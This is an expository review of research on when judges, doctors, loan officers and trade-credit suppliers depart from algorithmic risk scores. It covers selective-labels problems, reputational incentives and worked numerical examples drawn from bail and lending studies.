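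We also learn little from Kentucky about the penalty for lenient departures, because the law never recommended money bail for anyone. The evidence that people fear this penalty comes from cases such as the Milwaukee bail decision and from interviews. A school therapist whom Albright quotes would "feel nervous about the liability" of letting someone go after mental health software had rated them high risk.

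### Departing to look skilled

An employee who always agrees with the software may look unnecessary. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how worrying about this can lead people to depart from an algorithm's predictions too often. In the model, skilled employees predict better than the algorithm and unskilled ones predict worse, and only the employee knows which kind he is. He predicts an outcome after seeing the algorithm's prediction. His manager sees both predictions and, later, the outcome, and judges his skill from them.

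The firm would get the most accurate predictions if unskilled employees always followed the algorithm and skilled ones always used their own judgement. But then only skilled employees would depart from the algorithm, so any departure would prove skill. Unskilled employees would therefore start departing too, to look skilled. In the model's equilibrium, they depart some of the time, even though they know the algorithm is more likely to be right.

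In Weitzner's numerical example, half the employees are skilled and predict correctly 62 percent of the time. The other half are right 55 percent of the time, and the algorithm is right 60 percent of the time. If everyone did what was best for the firm, average accuracy would be 61 percent. Instead, unskilled employees follow the algorithm in only about 1.5 percent of the cases where they disagree with it, and average accuracy is 58.5 percent. This is lower than if the firm used the algorithm alone, and almost exactly the same as if it had no algorithm.

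Weitzner's formulas also give the manager's view of each employee. The manager starts out thinking that an employee has a 50 percent chance of being skilled, then revises this as follows:

| | Prediction was right | Prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employee departed from the algorithm | 53.4 percent | 46.2 percent |
| Employee followed the algorithm | 52.7 percent | 45.3 percent |

The manager thinks slightly better of an employee who was wrong on his own than of one who was wrong along with the algorithm, which is the opposite of a departure penalty. The differences are small, but they are enough to change what this employee does because he cares only about his reputation.

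In the model, the manager eventually learns the outcome whatever the employee decides. That does not happen when a loan is declined or a defendant is detained. The model fits European banks' internal grades better, because a bank can see whether an existing borrower defaults whatever grade the officer chose. Weitzner adds that the problem should be small if people make many decisions, because the manager soon learns who is skilled. The problem is therefore more likely to affect a banker who handles a few large business loans than one who handles hundreds of small ones.

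In Weitzner's model, a secure long-term wage that did not depend on performance would remove the motive to show off. Hiding the algorithm's prediction from the manager would also remove it, but European banks could hardly do this because they have to record every override and who made it.

An experiment with freelance workers provides some evidence that the motive is real. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports on 450 people hired through the online platform Upwork to sort images into categories with help from an AI system. The workers knew that a human resources specialist would evaluate them and that the best performers could win better-paid contracts. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

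In an experiment where freelancers sorted images with help from an AI, some relied on it less when an evaluator could see them doing so, and their performance suffered. They feared that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. The experiment shows that being watched can make people depart more from an algorithm's advice, at least when they mainly worry about looking weak. However, sorting images is very different from granting loans or bail, and mislabelling a picture does not risk a public scandal.

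### Evidence from medicine

Research on doctors suggests this worry has some basis. Weitzner cites a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations than to those who did not. But the patients were rating the doctors, not assigning blame after an injury. A patient might think less of a doctor for consulting a computer and still be angrier if the doctor ignored the computer's warning and someone died.

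Malpractice law gives doctors a reason to be cautious about departing from an algorithm's advice. As McLaughlin and Spiess point out, a doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she followed accepted medical practice. If hospitals come to treat the algorithm's advice as accepted practice, rejecting it could become harder to defend. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued, so the legal risk mainly discourages her from doing less than the algorithm recommends.

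Loan officers and judges may both want to look skilled and fear blame, but the wish to look skilled is probably weaker for judges, and the fear of blame stronger. A bank manager who reads the override log can notice an officer whose departures turn out well, and may promote her. A judge gets little credit for a successful release, because a defendant who returns to court as required does not make the news.

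## Why departures are hard to grade

A bank manager can reward a loan officer for good departures only if the manager can tell which ones were good. Often nobody can, because once the bank refuses a loan or a judge jails a defendant, nobody sees what the applicant or defendant would have done otherwise. Even when the results are known, an officer or judge may have made too few departures for a reviewer to separate skill from luck.

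### Missing outcomes

Outcomes are missing for refused applicants and detained defendants. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a human decision determines which cases receive an outcome, or "label". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this problem in both bail and bank lending.

Bail records from a large mid-Atlantic city show roughly how many results are missing. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases there from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges saw a risk score and a recommendation they were free to reject. The table applies the study's percentages to 100 typical defendants and counts people who did not pay money bail as detained.

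| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool recommends release** | 74 people, outcome known | 10 people (strict departures), outcome missing |
| **Tool recommends detention** | 9 people (lenient departures), outcome known | 7 people, outcome missing |

More than half of these departures are strict, and no record can show how many of those defendants would have stayed out of trouble.

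Reviewers can count what happened after lenient departures, but a worse result doesn't necessarily mean that the judges chose badly. Defendants whom judges released against the recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than those released as recommended. The tool had already rated these defendants as riskier, so a gap could appear even if the judges had picked out the safest people in the high-risk group. A fairer comparison would be with everyone the tool recommended detaining, but many of them stayed in jail, so reviewers can't observe how they would have behaved if released.

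### What a count of failures rewards

Suppose a bank earns €1,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses €9,000 on each default. Two officers each receive 100 applicants who score just below the cut-off. One approves 40 of them, and two default, so the bank makes €20,000. The other refuses all 100. A report on defaults among loans approved by override shows two for the first officer and none for the second, but omits the €20,000 that the second officer passed up.

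Using the default rate instead of the number of defaults would not solve this. If the first officer had approved only the ten safest applicants and all ten had repaid, her default rate would be zero, but the bank would have made half as much money.

A loan officer can also improve her record by refusing applicants who score above the cut-off. If her manager counts the defaults among her loans, the applicants she refuses cannot add to that count. Similarly, a judge can reduce the number of crimes committed by people she released by releasing fewer people, whether or not those she detains are dangerous.

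An experiment at a South African consumer lender suggests that such incentives matter. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports that the lender's senior managers thought branch staff were refusing too many people. Branch managers' pay depended partly on how well their loans performed. In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches identified 787 rejected applicants who were close to acceptable. Software then chose 325 of them at random and displayed a message saying their applications had been approved.

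Management told staff to follow the message, but staff gave loans to only 53 percent of these applicants. Karlan and Zinman attribute this to the staff's financial incentive to avoid risk. But the experiment did not vary anyone's pay, and staff may have had good reasons to distrust some of the applicants. Some evidence suggested that the extra loans were profitable, although much less so than the lender's ordinary loans.

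The lender approved some applicants at random to learn about people it would normally have refused, much as FICO recommends for high-side overrides. But staff could still turn these applicants down, so the lender still had no outcomes for the ones staff trusted least.

### When bad luck looks like bad judgement

Suppose an officer has made 40 lenient overrides on loans with an expected default rate of 10 percent. Her manager expects four defaults and finds seven.

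If each of the officer's 40 overrides had a 10 percent chance of default, independent of the others, the officer had about a 10 percent chance of seeing seven or more defaults through bad luck alone. In a bank with 50 equally able officers who each made 40 such overrides, about five would have that many defaults.

A manager who investigated everyone with seven or more defaults would also miss many officers with poor judgement. Suppose five of the 50 officers really choose worse borrowers, 15 percent of whom default. Each has only about a 39 percent chance of reaching seven defaults. On average, the manager would investigate two of these five, along with four or five of the 45 who had done nothing wrong.

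More cases make the comparison more reliable. If an officer made 400 overrides and 40 borrowers were expected to default, 70 or more would default by chance less than once in 100,000 times. But few officers would make 400 overrides on business loans, and by the time they had, the earliest decisions might be many years old.

Luck also plays a larger role when loans are not independent. If most of an officer's borrowers supply the same car factory and the factory closes, several may default together. The manager might count these defaults as separate failures even though they had the same cause.

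Courts have the same problem even with many more cases. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study averaged about 610 cases each, yet the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who did better than the tool. The study instead estimates what share of all judges did better or worse, after adjusting for chance. A chief judge can learn from such an estimate that some colleagues are probably making poor departures, but not which ones.

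### Getting the expected rate right

The officer with seven defaults looks bad only because her manager expected four. The manager based that figure on earlier loans, and below the cut-off most of those were also overrides. Officers approved those borrowers for reasons such as a new contract or a long record at the bank, so the borrowers may have been safer than other applicants with the same score. The manager may therefore be comparing the officer's borrowers with those her colleagues had picked out as good risks, rather than with typical applicants at that score.

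*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation to show how misleading past approvals can be. When the simulated lender tested its scoring model only on applicants it had already accepted, it expected that about 1.4 percent of the people the model approved would default. When the model chose from new applicants who represented the whole population, about 21 percent of those it approved were bad borrowers. The simulated applicants were unusually risky (only about 30 percent were good borrowers), so an ordinary bank should expect a smaller gap.

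Kozodoi and colleagues also had real data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved some loans at random. Estimates of the default rate among the people a model would approve were typically off by about 3.6 percentage points when they were based only on accepted applicants. The error fell to 1.3 points when the researchers included refused applicants, using an existing score to estimate how likely each was to default.

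Overrides make this correction harder. If a lender refuses people based only on facts in its data, a statistician can compare them with accepted people with the same facts. But suppose staff also refuse anyone who has a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, and the model's data omit these orders. Two applicants with identical data may then be quite different, so the accepted one is a poor guide to the refused one.

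De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when outcomes are missing for the people who were refused, even if the data include everything that influenced the decisions. A common correction gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble the refused. If every officer refuses a certain type of applicant, the data contain no accepted applicants of that type to weight.

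### Learning from random assignment

Researchers can estimate some missing outcomes when courts assign cases to judges at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a lenient judge might have released a defendant whom a strict judge detained. With enough cases, researchers can use the outcomes of defendants the lenient judge released to learn something about those the strict judge detained.

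In this invented example, a court randomly assigns 1,400 defendants to each of three judges. The low scorers are the 1,000 defendants in each group with the lowest risk scores. A failure is a missed court date or a new arrest.

| Judge | Low scorers released | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 49 | 7 percent |
| B | 800 | 64 | 8 percent |
| C | 900 | 81 | 9 percent |

The failure rate rises by one percentage point for every 100 extra people released. If this trend continued until a judge had released all 1,000 low scorers, 10 percent of them, or 100 people, would fail. Random assignment gave each judge a similar mix of people, so the estimate of 100 applies to all three judges.

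Judge B detained 200 of the 1,000 low scorers and released the other 800, of whom 64 failed. Since 100 failures were expected among all the low scorers, 36 of those she detained would have failed. She also released 200 defendants with higher scores, and 56 of them failed. In total, 120 of the 1,000 people she released failed, compared with the 100 expected if she had released all the low scorers instead.

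Her departures therefore caused 20 extra failures, even though she had some ability to spot danger. The low scorers she detained would have failed 18 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the low scorers she released. But the higher scorers she released in their place failed 28 percent of the time. A reviewer who looked only at recorded outcomes would have seen those 56 failures but not the 36 she prevented.

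The comparison keeps the number of releases the same, so it does not penalise a judge for being stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers. If she ranked defendants exactly as the tool did but released fewer of them, her failure rate would match the tool's at that release rate. Angelova and colleagues apply this comparison to data from 62 judges, repeating the estimate at a range of cut-offs to match each judge's release rate.

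The method depends on several assumptions:

- **Judges receive similar cases.** In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, one group of judges worked days and another covered nights and weekends, when the defendants might differ. The study therefore compared judges who worked at similar times. The method would fail if a senior judge took all the serious cases, or if loan officers mostly served their own long-standing customers.
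- **The trend continues.** In the example, nobody knows what Judge C's 100 detained low scorers would have done. If 60 of them were certain to fail, there would be 141 failures among all 1,000 low scorers, not 100. Judge B, with 120, would then have done better than the tool, although every number in the table would be the same.
- **Release means much the same thing for every judge.** If Judge C also sent people to drug treatment that kept them out of trouble, her results would be a poor guide to how defendants would behave after an ordinary release.

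Extending the trend is safest when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group. Many judges in the city did so at most cut-offs, which left few outcomes to estimate. Different ways of drawing the trend also gave similar results.

Without random assignment, the same records would have been almost useless for grading judges. The share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from zero, if all of the detained defendants would have failed if released, to as many as 98 percent, if none of them would have.

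### Testing for information the score lacks

A judge or loan officer can know something useful and still be less accurate overall than a score, as Judge B was. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing for such knowledge by checking whether a person's decisions predict outcomes among cases that look the same to the algorithm.

One study tested a method on 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse.

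Suppose a doctor sees two patients with the same nine facts. The doctor admits the one who takes blood thinners and sends the other home. The first then needs urgent treatment, and the second recovers. If we swap the two decisions on paper, the doctor has made two mistakes instead of none. If doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, swaps like this would improve their record about as often as they made it worse.

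Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made their record worse in 42 cases and better in two. The other swaps changed nothing, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A split of 42 to two is extremely unlikely by chance, so the doctors almost certainly had information that the score lacked. But the test needs a lot of data. With only 100 pairs, five swaps made the record worse and one made it better, which luck could more easily explain.

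By other measures, the doctors looked less accurate than a simple rule. They admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent turned out to need it, and made the right decision 55 percent of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time and caught almost as many of the patients in danger. If the hospital had compared only these accuracy figures, it might have replaced the doctors and lost what they knew.

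The test is hard to use on loan approvals or bail. If a loan officer approves one of two applicants with the same score and refuses the other, no one can observe whether the refused applicant would have repaid. The hospital largely avoided this problem because it could see whether patients sent home came back, and because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

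A bank could use the test more easily on companies that already have loans, because it can see their outcomes whatever grade they receive. But suppose the model gives two companies with the same data a grade of 6, and an officer moves one of them to grade 7. If the bank then raises that company's interest rate and the company defaults, the higher payments might have caused the default. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome.

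### Lawful aims outside the score

All of these methods assume that the reviewer knows what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, this was fairly simple because the law let bail judges consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new crime. Even there, a judge might reasonably worry more about violence than about missed court dates, and a count that treated them equally could make her look unskilled. The researchers therefore also checked each kind of failure separately.

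New Jersey judges may also detain someone to prevent interference with the case, which the Public Safety Assessment does not predict. If a man with low scores has threatened a witness, a judge who detains him departs from the scores without disputing them. An estimate that he would probably have returned to court and avoided arrest if released does not show that the judge was wrong.

The problem is greater at sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once. A Virginia judge might agree that a thief is unlikely to reoffend and still send him to jail because of how much he stole. No one can tell from his later record whether the punishment was fair.

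### Judges who change during an experiment

Courts can also run an experiment in which judges see scores in only some cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues ran one with a single judge, who saw the Public Safety Assessment only in even-numbered cases. Comparing the even- and odd-numbered cases shows how the scores affected her decisions, but only if seeing a score in one case does not change how she handles the next.

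*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that a judge's experience with a risk tool may change how she responds to its scores. If she sees scores often, she may come to rely on them. She may pay less attention to them if the tool labels too many people high risk or if she has seen it make mistakes. In bail cases, she can discover those mistakes only among the people she releases, so missing outcomes also affect her trust in the tool.

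Suppose a judge's detention rate would fall by 20 percentage points if she followed every recommendation. In an experiment that shows her scores in half her cases, she follows half of the recommendations she disagrees with, so her detention rate falls by 10 points in those cases. If the court later shows her a score in every case and she follows 70 percent of such recommendations, the fall will be 14 points. She will also depart from the recommendations less often, even though her skill and the tool haven't changed.

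An experiment can also overstate the effect. If seeing more high-risk labels makes a judge less attentive, she might follow 40 percent of those recommendations during the experiment and only 30 percent afterwards. The effect would then shrink from 8 points to 6. A court that used the experiment to decide how many departures are normal could set its limit too high or too low.

So far this concern is theoretical. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate what would happen if two or three judges had shared the cases and responded to scores in these ways. In one simulation, dividing the scores among the judges differently changed the measured effect for non-white women by up to ten times. But the judges were imaginary, and the simulation assumed they would respond in these ways.

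Imai and colleagues checked whether scores in earlier cases affected later decisions and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this check could not have detected such an effect. The check changed which cases came with scores but not the overall share that did, and they think the effect depends on that share. They suggest showing some judges a score in every case and others none. A court would need many judges for this, because a difference between two judges might have nothing to do with the scores.

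## Whether departures improve decisions

In the most detailed study of bail decisions, most judges did worse than the risk tool when they departed from it, and a minority did better. The evidence from lending is more favourable to departures. In one experiment, suppliers with more freedom to adjust a credit model's advice made better decisions, but only about customers with almost no public record.

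### Bail judges in one American city

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16 percent of defendants. The detailed figures below come from the 2023 working paper. The latest version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, has the same main result.

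Judges departed from the tool's recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the point where the recommendation changed from release to detention, which shows that judges still paid some attention to it.

About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool would have at the same release rate, meaning that more of the people they released missed court or faced a new arrest. On average, judges' departures raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, from roughly 13.5 percent to 15.9 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the tool's ranking would have prevented about 300 failures a year, saving society $2.8 million.

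The study also estimates that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Random choice would produce the failure rate of defendants as a whole, estimated at 14.7 percent. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13.2 of those 83 failed, a rate of about 16 percent. If releasing all 100 would have produced 14.7 failures, the 17 in jail would have added only 1.5, a rate of about 9 percent. On these figures, the defendants judges detained were less likely to fail than those they released.

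Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the failure rate, but not the number of failures. By the study's estimates, about 1,950 more people a year would have gone free, and their release would have been worth $58 million in earnings and government benefits. If 9 percent of them had failed, there would have been roughly 170 more failures a year.

The comparison with random choice is sensitive to sampling error. The estimate of 14.7 percent has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true figure could plausibly be 16.7 percent. In that case, about 21 percent of the detained defendants would have failed, and judges as a group would have done better than random choice.

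The comparison with the tool is more reliable. Under a more cautious method of filling in the missing outcomes, at least 87 percent of judges still performed worse than the tool. The share was 91 percent when the researchers weighted each failure by its cost to society, and 95 percent when they compared judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

### What separated the better judges

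About 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. The researchers could not reliably identify them, so they divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the tool, and the stronger group contained everyone else. The weaker group's failure rate was 3.5 percentage points above the tool's. The stronger group's was 1.5 points below the tool's, although some of its members probably did worse than the tool.

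These differences lasted, which suggests that they reflect more than luck. A judge whose estimated failure rate was one percentage point above the tool's in earlier cases was, on average, 0.69 points above it in later cases.

Judges' experience, sex, race and political party made no detectable difference, nor did having a law degree or having worked as a prosecutor. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this result was barely statistically significant. With eight characteristics tested, there is about a one in three chance that at least one would appear significant even if none had a real effect, assuming the tests are independent.

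The stronger judges did not depart from the risk scores less often, so counting overrides would have done little to help a chief judge in this city identify poor decision-makers. By contrast, in a hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which Angelova and colleagues cite, managers who frequently overrode a job test ended up with worse employees.

The stronger and weaker judges differed mainly in how they used information that the tool left out. The researchers built a model of each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. Each model gives a prior conviction or a pending charge the same weight every time, so it reproduces the judges' habits but not what they add in a particular case. The two models had almost the same failure rate, slightly higher than the tool's. The stronger judges did better than their model, so what they added case by case was useful, while the weaker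 judges did worse than theirs.

Adding details from the pretrial report to the imitation made little difference to this. Predictable habits explained only about 1 point of the weaker judges' 3.5-point shortfall. The other 2.5 points came from decisions the model could not predict, which the researchers interpret as noise and inconsistency.

The weaker judges were, however, less willing than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted failure well. They were more willing to release people for whom pretrial staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although these factors did predict failure.

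Weaker judges were also 9.9 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same score. The pretrial report had no information about a defendant's finances, so a judge had to guess what each person could pay. Suppose a judge sets bail at $5,000 for two men, each of whom must pay 10 percent to be released. If only the more dangerous man has $500, he goes home and the safer man stays in jail, even if the judge ranked their risk correctly.

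The stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. If supervision or treatment prevented some failures, these judges may have done better because they chose better conditions, rather than because they were better at predicting who was dangerous.

The reaction to unrelated violent arrests that Albright cites came from the weaker judges. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate did not detectably change after such cases. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of its working paper, shows the weaker judges' drop reaching about 12 points in the second shift.

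Across all judges, the release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points after such a case, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Most of the extra detentions were departures from a recommendation to release. The effect was gone by the fourth shift, though it should have lasted longer if judges had learned something real about risk. But the study cannot separate fear of blame from the tendency to overestimate risks that come easily to mind.

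The researchers then asked judges what they considered when setting money bail, and 28 replied. The stronger judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The sample is small, and people do not always describe their own reasoning accurately, but the answers fit the court records.

For about a third of judges, the gap between release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same estimated chance of failing was smaller than it would have been under the tool. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer by this measure.

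### Following release recommendations more often

RAND, a research institute, examined how much difference it makes when judges follow a risk assessment tool more closely. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time.

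Judges who followed the tool's recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges had the same recidivism rate. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more often. The researchers conclude that if the judges who followed the tool least followed it more often, they could release more people and narrow these disparities without affecting public safety.

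This comparison covers everyone assigned to a judge, including the people the judge detained, so it doesn't require guessing what those people would have done if released. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. One releases 20 and the other releases 65, and 15 of each judge's 100 defendants later commit a new crime. The stricter judge has jailed 45 more people with no visible benefit.

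Even with this result, some of the 45 might have offended if released, while jail might have made others more likely to offend later, for example by causing them to lose their jobs. The result also covers only new crimes, so a county would need other evidence to learn whether more people would miss court.

Judges often departed from the tool's recommendations because they penalised facts such as a defendant's criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. Judges' ages, their previous occupations and the areas they represented also helped predict how often they followed recommendations. But the characteristics the researchers observed explained only half of the variation between judges.

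The Data Collaborative for Justice, a research centre, found a similar pattern in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. The assessment estimates whether people will return to court. Judges were more likely to follow its recommendation of release without conditions when the person had no prior warrants, even though the assessment had already taken criminal history into account.

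A judge who departs from a risk score can easily count the same fact twice. Suppose a tool recommends release for anyone with 5 points or fewer, and a defendant has exactly 5, including 2 for a missed court date. The judge notices the missed date, thinks it makes him riskier than his score suggests, and detains him. She has treated him as though he had 7 points. This would be reasonable if the tool gave missed dates too little weight, but otherwise his score already accounted for the missed date adequately.

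In the mid-Atlantic study, both groups of judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was on probation or parole than one with the same score who was not, even though the score already took this into account. Models that copied the judges' habits had a slightly higher failure rate than the tool, so the extra weight judges gave to such facts seems to have made their decisions slightly worse.

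The Data Collaborative for Justice also linked racial differences in New York judges' release decisions to their tendency to overrate risk factors correlated with race and ethnicity, such as criminal history. In violent felony cases where the assessment recommended release without conditions, judges ordered it for 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of white defendants.

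### What judges say about their reasons

Some departures have aims other than better prediction. For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three parts of the United States who used the Public Safety Assessment. (The "override" in the title is careful thought overriding a judge's first instinct, which the researchers suggest a risk score can prompt.) Those interviewed described a tension between the tool's statistics and their own efforts to learn about a defendant's life. The judges also looked at criminal records and past violence to assess how blameworthy a defendant was.

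Blameworthiness and risk are different. A man who committed a brutal assault twenty years ago and served his sentence may be highly blameworthy but now unlikely to miss court or offend again. If a judge detains him because of that assault, her departure from the risk score will not improve any measure of pretrial failure. It may also be improper, since bail decisions come before any finding of guilt on the current charge.

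The law can lead judges to depart from a tool's predictions. New York law requires judges to consider a long list of factors. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), which covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023, notes that some of these factors are missing from the assessment and may have no statistical relationship to court attendance. Judges must also, under the same law, choose the restrictions necessary to make sure the person returns. A judge could therefore depart from the assessment because of a factor she is required to consider, and predict court attendance less accurately as a result.

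Some judges also doubt the legitimacy of risk scores, and *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) examines how such doubts affect judges' use of the scores in pretrial decisions. A judge with these doubts might set a score aside without having better information about the defendant.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia judges began to receive risk assessments for some people convicted of felonies. They found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

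In the working-paper version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges took the scores into account, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age was part of the explanation. According to the 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, judges systematically treated young defendants leniently despite their high risk of reoffending. If a 19-year-old man and a 45-year-old man with the same criminal record commit the same theft, the younger man is statistically more likely to steal again, so a tool that considers only risk will rate him higher. But a judge who thinks he is less mature, and therefore less to blame, will want to give him the shorter sentence.

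Departing from a risk score to give a young defendant a shorter sentence looks like an error if the only aim is to prevent crime by keeping the riskiest people in prison, but it looks sound if punishment should reflect how much a person is to blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the algorithm's recommendations. Incarceration would have fallen overall, but young people would have received longer sentences. A legislature could reasonably want less incarceration but not longer sentences for young people, in which case it would want judges to stop some departures and continue others.

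### An experiment with trade credit

Lending offers better evidence on the effect of discretion, because a credit company randomly chose some lenders to receive it. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, an arrangement called trade credit. They subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that used a neural network to predict whether customers would pay on time. For each customer, the platform gave a credit score and a recommended credit line, the most that the supplier should let the customer owe.

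Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with the company to design a slider that let suppliers raise or lower the recommended credit line. The instructions asked suppliers to use it for their "expertise and private information". The 428 suppliers had close to 500,000 customers in total. A random half received the slider, and the rest continued to see only the model's scores and credit lines.

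Suppliers in the control group could still lend more or less than the model advised, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The slider changed behaviour. The treatment group's deviation from the recommended credit lines showed an 18 percent larger increase than the control group's, but this figure does not measure whether suppliers' decisions improved.

The suppliers used their new freedom to raise some customers' credit lines and cut others', but they did not lend more in total. The average increase was much larger than the average cut. Costello and colleagues judged the results across each supplier's whole portfolio, giving more weight to customers who received more credit.

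A supplier can improve its credit portfolio without refusing anyone. Suppose it lends €100,000 to each of two customers, one of whom pays 10 percent of its bills late and the other 2 percent. On average, 6 percent of the credit is paid late. If the supplier moves €50,000 from the slower payer to the faster one, the average falls to 4 percent. Both customers still have credit, so the supplier can see how both behave.

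Overall, customers of the suppliers with the slider later paid more promptly and had better credit scores than customers of the control group. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public financial statements or social media accounts. The two groups did equally well with publicly listed firms and with private firms that were on social media.

This result narrows a common argument for human judgement in lending. Economists have long thought that small private firms benefit from a lender who knows them, because they publish so little information. In this experiment, the model apparently learned enough from other sources to match the suppliers' judgement of many such firms. The suppliers' judgement helped only when the model had almost no information about a firm.

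Discretion made credit risk worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. But suppliers with the slider gained more future orders from these customers than the control group did. If a larger credit line brings in €100,000 of extra sales at a 20 percent profit margin and raises expected losses from unpaid bills by €8,000, the supplier is €12,000 better off, even though the decision would look like a mistake if judged on credit risk alone. The researchers could not observe suppliers' incentives, so they could not confirm that suppliers accepted the extra risk to win more sales.

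The experiment was short and covered only trade credit, so it cannot show how discretion would affect a bank's mortgages over ten years. Costello also served on the platform's advisory board, which she and her co-authors disclosed. A finding that customers often do not need to adjust the company's model would have suited the company, but so would other results.

### Overrides at German savings banks

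Steffen, Puri and Rocholl (2012) found in *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* that loan officers at German savings banks used discretion widely when deciding on loans to ordinary customers, especially existing customers and those of medium credit quality. The data covered more than 1 million loan applications, according to an earlier version of the paper (Rocholl, Puri and Steffen, 2011).

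Officers relied mainly on soft information for customers with no credit history, who were often young. For those with a history, they relied mainly on hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line.

The researchers found no evidence that loans approved through discretion performed differently from other loans. Costello and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 study by Degryse and others, in which discretion helped predict defaults better than public information alone could. But equal performance does not necessarily mean the German officers lacked skill.

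Suppose 3 percent of a bank's ordinary loans default, and so do 3 percent of the loans its officers approve by override. The table shows two situations that would produce these figures.

| | Officers chose well | Officers added nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate on ordinary loans | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| Default rate if the bank had approved every applicant eligible for an override | 6 percent | 3 percent |
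| Default rate on the overrides officers approved | 3 percent | 3 percent |

In the first situation, the officers found safe borrowers in a risky group, and the bank gained good customers it would otherwise have lost. In the second, the bank would have done as well by choosing at random. The two situations differ in the second row, which the bank cannot see because the outcomes are missing.

Either way, equal performance is good news for a bank worried about its losses. If the overrides were lenient, officers made more loans without a detectable increase in risk.

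### Why the results differ

People are more likely to improve on a score when they know something relevant that it leaves out. The suppliers dealt directly with their customers and could learn of a lost contract or a change of owner before it appeared in any database. The bail judges had far less opportunity to learn anything. They usually decided from the pretrial report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes by video link. The judge typically asked no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Nobody has measured judges' departures in the same way after full hearings with witnesses, so it is unknown whether they would do equally badly there.

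Extra information helps only if the person knows how much weight to give it. Both groups of judges in the mid-Atlantic city read the same kind of report, but one group made worse decisions by using it. A missing telephone number was new information because the tool had not used it, but it was a weak predictor of whether a defendant would fail.

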